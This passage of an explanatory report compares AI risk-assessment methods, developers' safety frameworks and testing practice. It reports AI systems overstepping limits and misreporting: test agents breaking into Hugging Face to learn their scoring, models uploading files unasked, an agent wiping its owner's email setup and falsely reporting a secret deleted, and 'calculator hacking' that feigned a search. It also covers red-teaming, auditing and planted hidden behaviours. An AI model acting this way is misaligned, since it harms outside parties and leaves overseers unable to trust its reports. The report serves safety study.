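| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $108 million |

The loss rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.7. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the extra groups account for about 18% of the increase, and the extra attempts and easier break-ins for about 41% each. A defender could use these shares to choose between patching software and disrupting gangs.

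The figures without AI come from past incidents, threat reports and expert review. For the figures with AI, SaferAI asks experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate each factor if criminals had that model. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. SaferAI can then use these estimates to work out a new model's risk from its benchmark results. This assumes that the tasks are good indicators of what criminals could do, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password.

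SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts about the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five task levels, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so it never combines one person's pessimism about break-ins with another's optimism about damage.

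In the resulting distribution for the ransomware scenario, a minority of very large losses pulled the mean above at least three-quarters of the simulated values. A single wide estimate can also raise the mean. Suppose an expert's best guess for damage is $100,000, but the fitted range runs from $20,000 to $1.4 million. SaferAI's formula for the mean gives the best guess four times as much weight as each limit, so the mean is (20,000 + 4 × 100,000 + 1,400,000) / 6, or about $303,000.

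SaferAI also had a language model simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% lower reduces the total by a factor of 11. In the most extreme case, the human experts estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given a gap that large.

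### The case for ranks

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors often can't justify numbers like these. People may agree that losing money is worse than a minor inconvenience and that bodily harm is worse than both, but they would probably disagree about how much worse. Recording only the order avoids claiming to know the size of those differences.

The argument is strongest when harms differ in kind. The MIT scale puts "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as more than a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths. SaferAI expresses all harm in its cyber scenarios in dollars for simplicity, although an attack on infrastructure can also kill people. A reader who disagrees with how different harms are converted into a single unit has little reason to accept the total.

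Vei and colleagues used 816 annotations of recorded AI incidents to build an index from ranks. They ranked nine groups of people by the severity of harm to them, from artists (1) to the general public (9), and stressed that this ranking was only an illustration. To score each category of harm, they subtracted one half from the average rank of the affected groups and divided the result by nine. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2. Financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

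However, Vei and colleagues space the ranks equally, so the index treats the step from artists to the next group as equal to the step from government to the general public. They wanted to avoid this kind of assumption, and could have done so by reporting the median rank, which Stevens's rules allow for ordinal data.

The order in which assessors rank the nine groups matters even more. Political and economic harm can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on that order, and the illustrative order puts it almost at the maximum. Vei and colleagues tested up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups and found that the ranking of harms barely changed. But five such swaps can reverse at most 5 of the 36 pairs of groups, so the test covers only fairly small disagreements about whose suffering is worse.

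These are faults in one index, and a better ordinal method could avoid some of them. But no ranking shows how large a risk is. If every AI harm became ten times as common, the order would stay the same. The index has this limitation too, because it uses each group's share of the incidents in a category, so a category with 10 incidents can score as high as one with 10,000.

### The case for numbers

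A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs some idea of how large the risk is. It may also need to know whether several moderate risks together exceed one large risk, which a ranking alone can't show. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks of linked probabilities as a basis for such decisions.

Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its makers have good reason to review their assumptions, whereas if they had predicted only a "significant" rise, they could argue about what the word meant. Numbers also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement, such as different estimates of how many new gangs AI will attract.

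SaferAI has some evidence that reviewers notice bad figures. Its researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, which past incidents can help a reviewer judge.

The simulated experts' estimates implied that AI would reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. The team traced this strange result partly to the language model's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those used for attacks without AI. This removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average. With ratings such as "high" and "medium", the team might not have noticed the error.

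The other seven scenarios showed an increase in risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because SaferAI had selected only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably.

Dividing a risk into many factors can also multiply errors. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 25%, the product is about nine times too high. The model omits some connections between factors. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader asked whether attacks would soar if they became very profitable, and whether victims would then improve their defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between attackers' success rate and the number of attackers.

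The estimates are also difficult to check against outcomes. SaferAI plans to record predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. Security companies might notice a large change in ransomware attacks, but its cause would be hard to establish because AI models and criminals' methods are changing at the same time. Comparing two sets of expert estimates is easier, but Murray and colleagues recognise that both could be wrong. A comparison with the MIT panel wouldn't be fully independent either, because Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both SaferAI papers, is also an author of the MIT study.

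### A step nobody has measured

Suppose an assessor wants to know how often criminals would break into small firms with a model that can solve every BountyBench task. No such model existed when SaferAI asked its experts, so there were no break-ins to count, and an answer in any of three forms would have relied on judgement. An expert on the MIT panel would have had to include this possibility in an overall rating for cyberattacks. A SaferAI expert would have written down a probability, perhaps 0.3. An assessor using ranks might have called a break-in more likely than a successful theft of data.

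An advantage of the explicit probability is that someone can replace the 0.3 when evidence arrives and recalculate the loss. An expert can also give a range, such as 0.02 to 0.6, to show uncertainty that a bare rank doesn't show. The danger is that someone later copies the 0.3 into a summary without the range, and readers could mistake it for a measurement.

Numerical estimates therefore seem better for ransomware, where losses have a common unit and assessors can eventually check the estimates against outcomes. They are harder to defend for loss of democracy or human rights, where experts may not even agree on what to count. For those harms, ordinal ratings are a more honest way to express expert judgment, provided that assessors state whose ordering they used and don't average the ratings.

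### A scenario nobody wrote

SaferAI's team chose nine of the 560 possible combinations of its categories of attackers, targets and methods. It favoured types of attack that had happened before, and acknowledges that this could exclude new ones, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program against autonomous vehicles. It argues that such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

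None of SaferAI's nine scenarios centres on a self-spreading computer worm like WannaCry or NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti (2025) examine that threat in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, dividing it into attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage. Treating the nine results as the total cyber risk would leave out such worms, even though another team had thought of them.

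The MIT panel's broader categories may do slightly better, because an expert rating "weapons and cyberattacks" could have allowed for worms, or for an attack the expert couldn't describe. Murray and colleagues note that when experts estimate specific routes, they can miss possibilities that an overall judgement would have included. But nobody can tell from a rating of 21% how much of it, if any, is for attacks the experts hadn't imagined. *AI Harmonics* relies on recorded incidents, so a kind of harm with no incident on record adds nothing to its scores.

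Probability networks can account for missing routes with a "leak" term. Suppose the probability that criminals can enter a firm is 20% through its website and 10% through a deceptive email. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. A leak of 5% for all other routes raises this to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 31.6%.

SaferAI set its leak terms to zero to keep its first models simple, while acknowledging that it hadn't included every route. A positive value would at least have made its allowance for the missing routes explicit. But choosing 5% instead of 1% or 20% would have required a judgement about attacks nobody had described, with even less evidence than NASA had for its margins.

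## The hazard lists of AI developers and the European code of practice

SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios omitted computer worms, so one research team's total left them out. An AI developer that leaves a danger off its own list may never test for it or build safeguards against it. By late 2025, twelve developers had published such lists in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company watches for and what it will do if a model becomes capable enough to cause them.

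### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tests its major models for a short list of dangerous abilities, which it calls tracked categories. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability goes on the list if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm |
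| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm in this way, at this scale or at this cost with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it |

Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still rating models against its thresholds in September 2026.

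The second criterion differs from the others because a danger is no smaller for being hard to measure, and may deserve more attention for that reason. OpenAI deals with this partly through a second list of "research categories", for which it develops threat models and tests. The five categories cover a model acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and copying itself, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. Any of them could later become a tracked category.

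Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company still bans using its products to manipulate political views.

The first criterion matters most for unlisted hazards, because someone has to describe how a hazard could lead to severe harm before OpenAI can track it. A danger that nobody has thought of can't qualify. This isn't a failing of OpenAI's, since no company can write a test for something it hasn't imagined. But the criteria only filter candidates, so the company still needs another way to find them.

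### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each tracked category. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a model at Critical opens a new route "with no ready precedent".

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human intervention |
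| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

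These ordinal levels rate what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm, as do the US military's control categories for software. The level determines the work required. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model, and at Critical it must also have them during development. The company considers likelihood when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but it sets no numerical limit for that judgment.

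The ratings are also ordered only within a category. A High rating in biology means a greater chance of terrorist attacks, while a High rating in self-improvement mainly means that research may be speeding up and that OpenAI needs better security. A model with two High ratings isn't obviously more or less dangerous than a model with one Critical rating.

OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance, and reaching one suggests that a model has crossed a threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. This is sensible, but it means that later testing could overturn a finding of "not High".

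An earlier version of the framework also had low and medium levels. OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in its work. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Fortune also reported that experts were split over the rewrite, with some welcoming the clearer categories and stronger emphasis on threats such as models evading their safeguards.

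In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI gave its Astra model the top rating, Critical, for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to get that rating in any category.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, calls it a plan of action and not a set of commitments. The policy's main product is a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Critics objected that the company had given up its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that a model was safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility in an exchange that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

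Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organized around three threats: automated AI research, chemical or biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment here means that a model with important responsibilities pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Anthropic gives its conclusions in ordered words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. These ratings show that the risk rose but not by how much, so it could have doubled or grown a hundredfold.

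Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", each of which describes an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. It calls every such threshold "critical", while OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found similar thresholds in nine developers' policies.

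### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that justify including a risk in a framework. The model must make the harm noticeably easier to cause than existing tools do. The harm must be severe and widespread. There must be a credible route to it, though it needn't be likely. And the harm must arrive too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for anyone to wait and react. OpenAI's criteria are similar but also require the risk to be measurable.

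The argument for a short list is that frameworks trigger unusual and expensive measures, including a halt to development, which would be absurd for most AI harms because ordinary company policies can deal with them. For example, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. No company could apply measures like that to each of the 1,725 risks behind the MIT panel's taxonomy. NASA's experience also supports a short list, because its managers had thousands of top-category items and no good way to tell which ones mattered.

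This is a strong argument for reserving expensive safeguards for a few risks, but a much weaker one for looking for only a few. Offshore operators finish searching for hazards before they start rating them. An AI developer could likewise keep a long list of candidate hazards, record why it set most of them aside, and still spend nearly all its safeguard budget on three.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), grades 12 companies' frameworks and reports that nine of the companies monitor two to four areas of risk. Most don't explain why they left others out. Cohere does explain, and says it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication partly because the research on them is immature. NOPSEMA, by contrast, advises offshore operators to include hazards in unclear cases.

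Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't applies here too. A reader who sees "biological", "cyber" and "self-improvement", each with carefully worded thresholds, may assume that somebody checked everything else and found it less serious. OpenAI did publish a reason for leaving out persuasion, but a developer can't publish a reason for leaving out a danger it never considered.

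### Near-zero marks for unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each criterion 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, where 0% means the company doesn't mention the subject. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and OpenAI had 33%. The median was 18%.

Every company scored between 0% and 10% on the search for unknown risks. A high score required a commitment to a process for finding new kinds of danger, such as open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list, and no company made that commitment. Amazon and G42 indicated that their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks".

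The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, used a more detailed breakdown in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. These are the scores for the search for unknown risks.

| Criterion | Weight | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own search: method, time and access to the model | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Company's own search: expertise | 21% | 10% | 0% |
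| Outsiders' search: expertise | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsiders' search: time and access to the model | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Outsiders' search: promise not to interfere with the findings | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | 3% | 0% |

The institute bases 70% of the marks on the company's own search and 30% on outsiders' searches, which gives the weights above. OpenAI's total is 0.21 × 10% + 0.10 × 10%, or about 3%.

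The search for unknown risks makes up 20% of the mark for risk identification, which makes up 25% of the whole assessment. It is therefore worth 5% of the total, and a company that ignored unknown risks could still score 95%.

These two sets of marks shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The institute's criteria have nearly the same names and numbering as SaferAI's, so the marks agree mostly because they come from asking similar questions about similar documents.

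The percentages are also ordinal ratings, so averaging them has the usual problems. This affects the near-zero marks less than the overall rankings, because all the companies are at or next to the bottom of the scale.

### Do the grades measure practice?

A grader who reads only a framework can miss good practice. Anthropic described open-ended testing of its models in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers look for emerging risks by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts outside the areas they already track. A company that regularly did both would still score zero if its framework didn't mention them.

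Errors in the other direction are more worrying. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document of test results, although it had committed to sharing them. Anthropic got the highest marks of the 12 for treating risks. It had listed help with biological weapons as a risk and built filters against it, but The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on some contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026.

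Rankings also depend on which evidence graders accept. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

A low mark is therefore good evidence that a company has made no firm public promise, but we can infer fairly little from it about what the company's staff do. A missing promise still matters, because outsiders can't hold a company to a search it never promised to make. The marks cover the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

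### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets them by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

Signatories to the code must always assess four "specified" systemic risks. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The companies' own lists only partly overlap with these four.

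| Risk | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's August 2026 report | Google DeepMind, as graded in 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear | Research category | No separate threat model | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threat model | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Not one of the four |
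| Misalignment or loss of control | Research categories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No separate threat model | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU's rules. The company says that this document overlaps with its original framework and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A risk can therefore be on one of a company's lists but not on another.

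Besides the four risks, signatories must list others that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on sources such as research literature, incident reports, experience with similar models and information from the EU's AI Office. They then consider the nature and source of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. The code also calls for some open-ended testing. All 12 company frameworks lacked this duty to search for other risks, but the code leaves signatories a lot of room to decide when they have searched enough.

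For each systemic risk, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may give the result in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. The code's examples include a one-word rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix with percentages and amounts in euros.

This flexibility is understandable, since the Frontier Model Forum admits that AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative and that any numbers usually come from experts, not historical records. But the flexibility makes estimates hard to compare. If one company rated a risk "moderate" and another put it at 1% to 5%, the AI Office couldn't tell from the ratings which company was more worried. A company could also use "critical" for a level of risk in its EU paperwork and for a level of AI capability in its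 own framework.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act lets the Commission fine these developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. A California law requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation. Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague promise is harder to break.

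### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, without being asked to. OpenAI said the agents got access to the internet, exploited flaws and reached a limited amount of private data, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

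OpenAI's framework at the time covered most elements of the incident. Cybersecurity was a tracked category, and OpenAI had warned there about models that could get past the barriers and monitoring meant to contain them. The framework's research categories included cyberattacks without human direction and attempts to undermine safeguards. It had no entry for agents that attack an outside company during a test to find out about their marks. Whether the hazard counts as unlisted depends on how closely an entry has to match the event, as with the omitted antibiotic doses in the hospital study.

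The framework was weaker on timing. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI required security controls during development, but it required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only for large-scale internal use. The safeguard requirement therefore did not cover the evaluation during which the break-in happened.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar gap in the company's monitoring. Staff had concentrated on internal use and the main training runs, which they considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI doesn't say whether the July evaluation was one of the unmonitored runs. If it was, the failure looks more like a bad screening decision than a failure to think of the hazard, because staff had ranked the activities by risk and a lower-ranked one caused the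 accident.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts said basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI blamed both its own controls and the unexpectedly fast progress of its models.

The damage was also far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A framework that covers only catastrophes has no obvious place for a small accident, even one that shows how a large accident could start. There had been earlier signs among six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, once in October and once in January. The uploads bring to mind the scorched O-rings on early Shuttle flights, though it isn't clear when anyone at OpenAI noticed the uploads.

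Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records of model activity. The fourth was in a set of records that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is much better evidence than the first scan, but only about this kind of incident. If a model did something harmful without leaving signs of internet access, the record of it would probably be among the 98% that Claude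 did not review.

### What OpenAI changed

By 18 August, OpenAI had already responded by separating its riskier research systems more strictly from the internet, pausing some training for two weeks, and extending monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. If the monitoring flags a serious breach and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

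In September the company set deadlines for disclosing incidents: six business days for simple cases, 12 for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for such safety cases, though OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration.

The August measures weren't enough, and OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also had to pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release.

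Most of these changes guard against a repeat of what happened in July. The exceptions are OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that the evaluators will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It also reports that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and, by the attorney general's count, dozens of other incidents. The agreements address the near-zero marks better than a new sentence in the framework would, provided the evaluators can choose what to investigate.

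### METR's doubts about a "low" rating

Anthropic's August report goes further than most in addressing undiscovered hazards. The company claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. Most hazard lists assume that their threat modelling is sufficient without saying so, which leaves reviewers no claim to dispute.

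Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four narrower ones, each based on different evidence. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models and from tests of the current models, but only "somewhat unlikely" from deliberate attempts to train badly behaved models and from a review of the actual training.

Four modest findings could together provide strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at a probability of 50%, and that "unlikely" evidence alone would cut this to 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and "somewhat unlikely" evidence to 40% (odds of 2 to 3). If there are two findings of each kind and all four are independent, the odds multiply to 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36, or a probability of about 2.7%. But if one blind spot could explain all four findings, the probability might stay close to 20%. For example, the model could recognise tests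 and behave well in them, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

METR's staff reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

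Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

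Their most important doubt was whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose the methods give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 80% of the time when it is higher. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the risk is low should be only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, confident after seeing "low". If the methods missed a higher risk just 10% of the time, the same rating would justify about 90% confidence. Nobody knows the real figures, which would have to come from trials in which somebody plants a problem and checks whether the methods find it.

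The argument that risk is low because models have limited abilities also gets weaker with each new model. Anthropic warns that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, so the "low" rating from August 2026 may be a poor guide to the models of 2027.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that the word "low" alone does not convey.

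## Testing AI models for behaviour nobody listed

The European code of practice calls for some open-ended testing, but most published safety tests cover only behaviour somebody has already named. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorted them using a grid of knowns and unknowns.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
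|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts |
| Known unknowns | 33 | New ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | Problems documented in other research, such as errors on unfamiliar kinds of data |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | Unforeseen behaviour, for example when several agents interact |

The reviewers searched for papers that combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". Two of them first coded the same 10 items and compared labels, then the team clarified the rules. They divided the coding among themselves, had a second person check each batch and settled disagreements by discussion. After 160 benchmarks they were finding no new patterns, so they coded another 50 to make sure, then stopped. They treat the exact counts as indicative.

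Coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 170 to 2, but the review's choice of material may explain part of it. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so its designers usually have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Researchers who explore a model without such a rule may not call their work a benchmark, in which case the search would have missed it. The review is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores reveal little about unlisted behaviour, but weaker evidence that nobody is looking for it.

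Most of the benchmarks also don't rate how severe a failure is. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In exploratory red teaming, people try to make a system fail in any way they can think of. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six AI agents with email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers, most of whom didn't own the agent they were talking to, tried to trick or break the agents.

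The team published 11 cases of failure. In one, someone other than the agent's owner asked it for the Social Security number contained in an email, and the agent refused. When asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The agent would have passed a benchmark that included only the first request.

Another agent had promised to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. With the stranger's approval, it reset its owner's entire email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox. An assessor might easily list "agent leaks a secret" as a hazard without considering that an agent could disable its owner's email to protect a secret.

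Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which agents resisted, for example when asked to fake an email's sender or tamper with data. They didn't try to estimate failure rates, because a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

Some hazards would have been hard to find in this study. The agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people prompted most of what the agents did, so the testers had little chance to see what happens when agents work alone for days. The testers were also all AI researchers, who may not try what an ordinary customer would.

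### Auditors that invent scenarios

Testing of this kind takes a lot of people's time, so developers also use AI models as testers. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes how one such system, Petri, works. A researcher gives an auditor model a suspicion to investigate, for example that another model deceives its users. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the other model calls, and continues for several turns. A judge model then scores the transcript. The auditor may invent situations the researcher would not have imagined, but it is still testing for behaviour the researcher has listed.

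Researchers can test how well such auditing works by planting problems in models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to resist disclosing them. AI investigators question the models using various tools.

When an automated test was set up to look for a particular behaviour, it could reliably bring that behaviour out. The investigators weren't told what to look for, and how much their tools helped varied greatly with how researchers had trained the model. Some tools could point to the right answer, but the investigators didn't always use them well. An investigator's success on one model is therefore a poor guide to what it would find in another. Even a perfect score would cover only behaviours the researchers had thought to plant.

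Invented scenarios can also look contrived. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to avoid this by continuing from records of real coding sessions.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Testers can also look for anything that has changed between two versions of a model, without saying what kind of change they expect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this in three steps:

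1. Both versions answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and suggests how the versions differ.
3. Another language model receives the suggestion and a new answer, and judges which version wrote it. The team keeps a suggestion only if it helps with this task more than chance would explain.

The researchers first planted 36 personas, one at a time, by adding an instruction to one version's prompt. In every run, at least one suggestion described the planted persona, even though the team counted only prompts about other personas. This was a fairly easy test because the instruction was present every time the model answered.

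They then tried the method on a model in which they had edited ten facts, including one about Albania's capital. The edited model tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. An ordinary yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change.

The method's results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For a model modified to forget Harry Potter, it confirmed none of its 135 suggestions on prompts about personality, but about 10 of 50 on prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method may miss rare failures, because it compares typical answers. It would also miss any fault that both versions of the model share.

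Other researchers compare the models' internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this as a way to uncover "unknown unknowns", but only as a first step before proper validation.

OpenAI tests models on its customers' real conversations instead of prepared prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches those replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. When applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had not been tracking this behaviour before the release. The result is encouraging, but it is only one find, of a fairly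 common behaviour.

### Rating what the testers find

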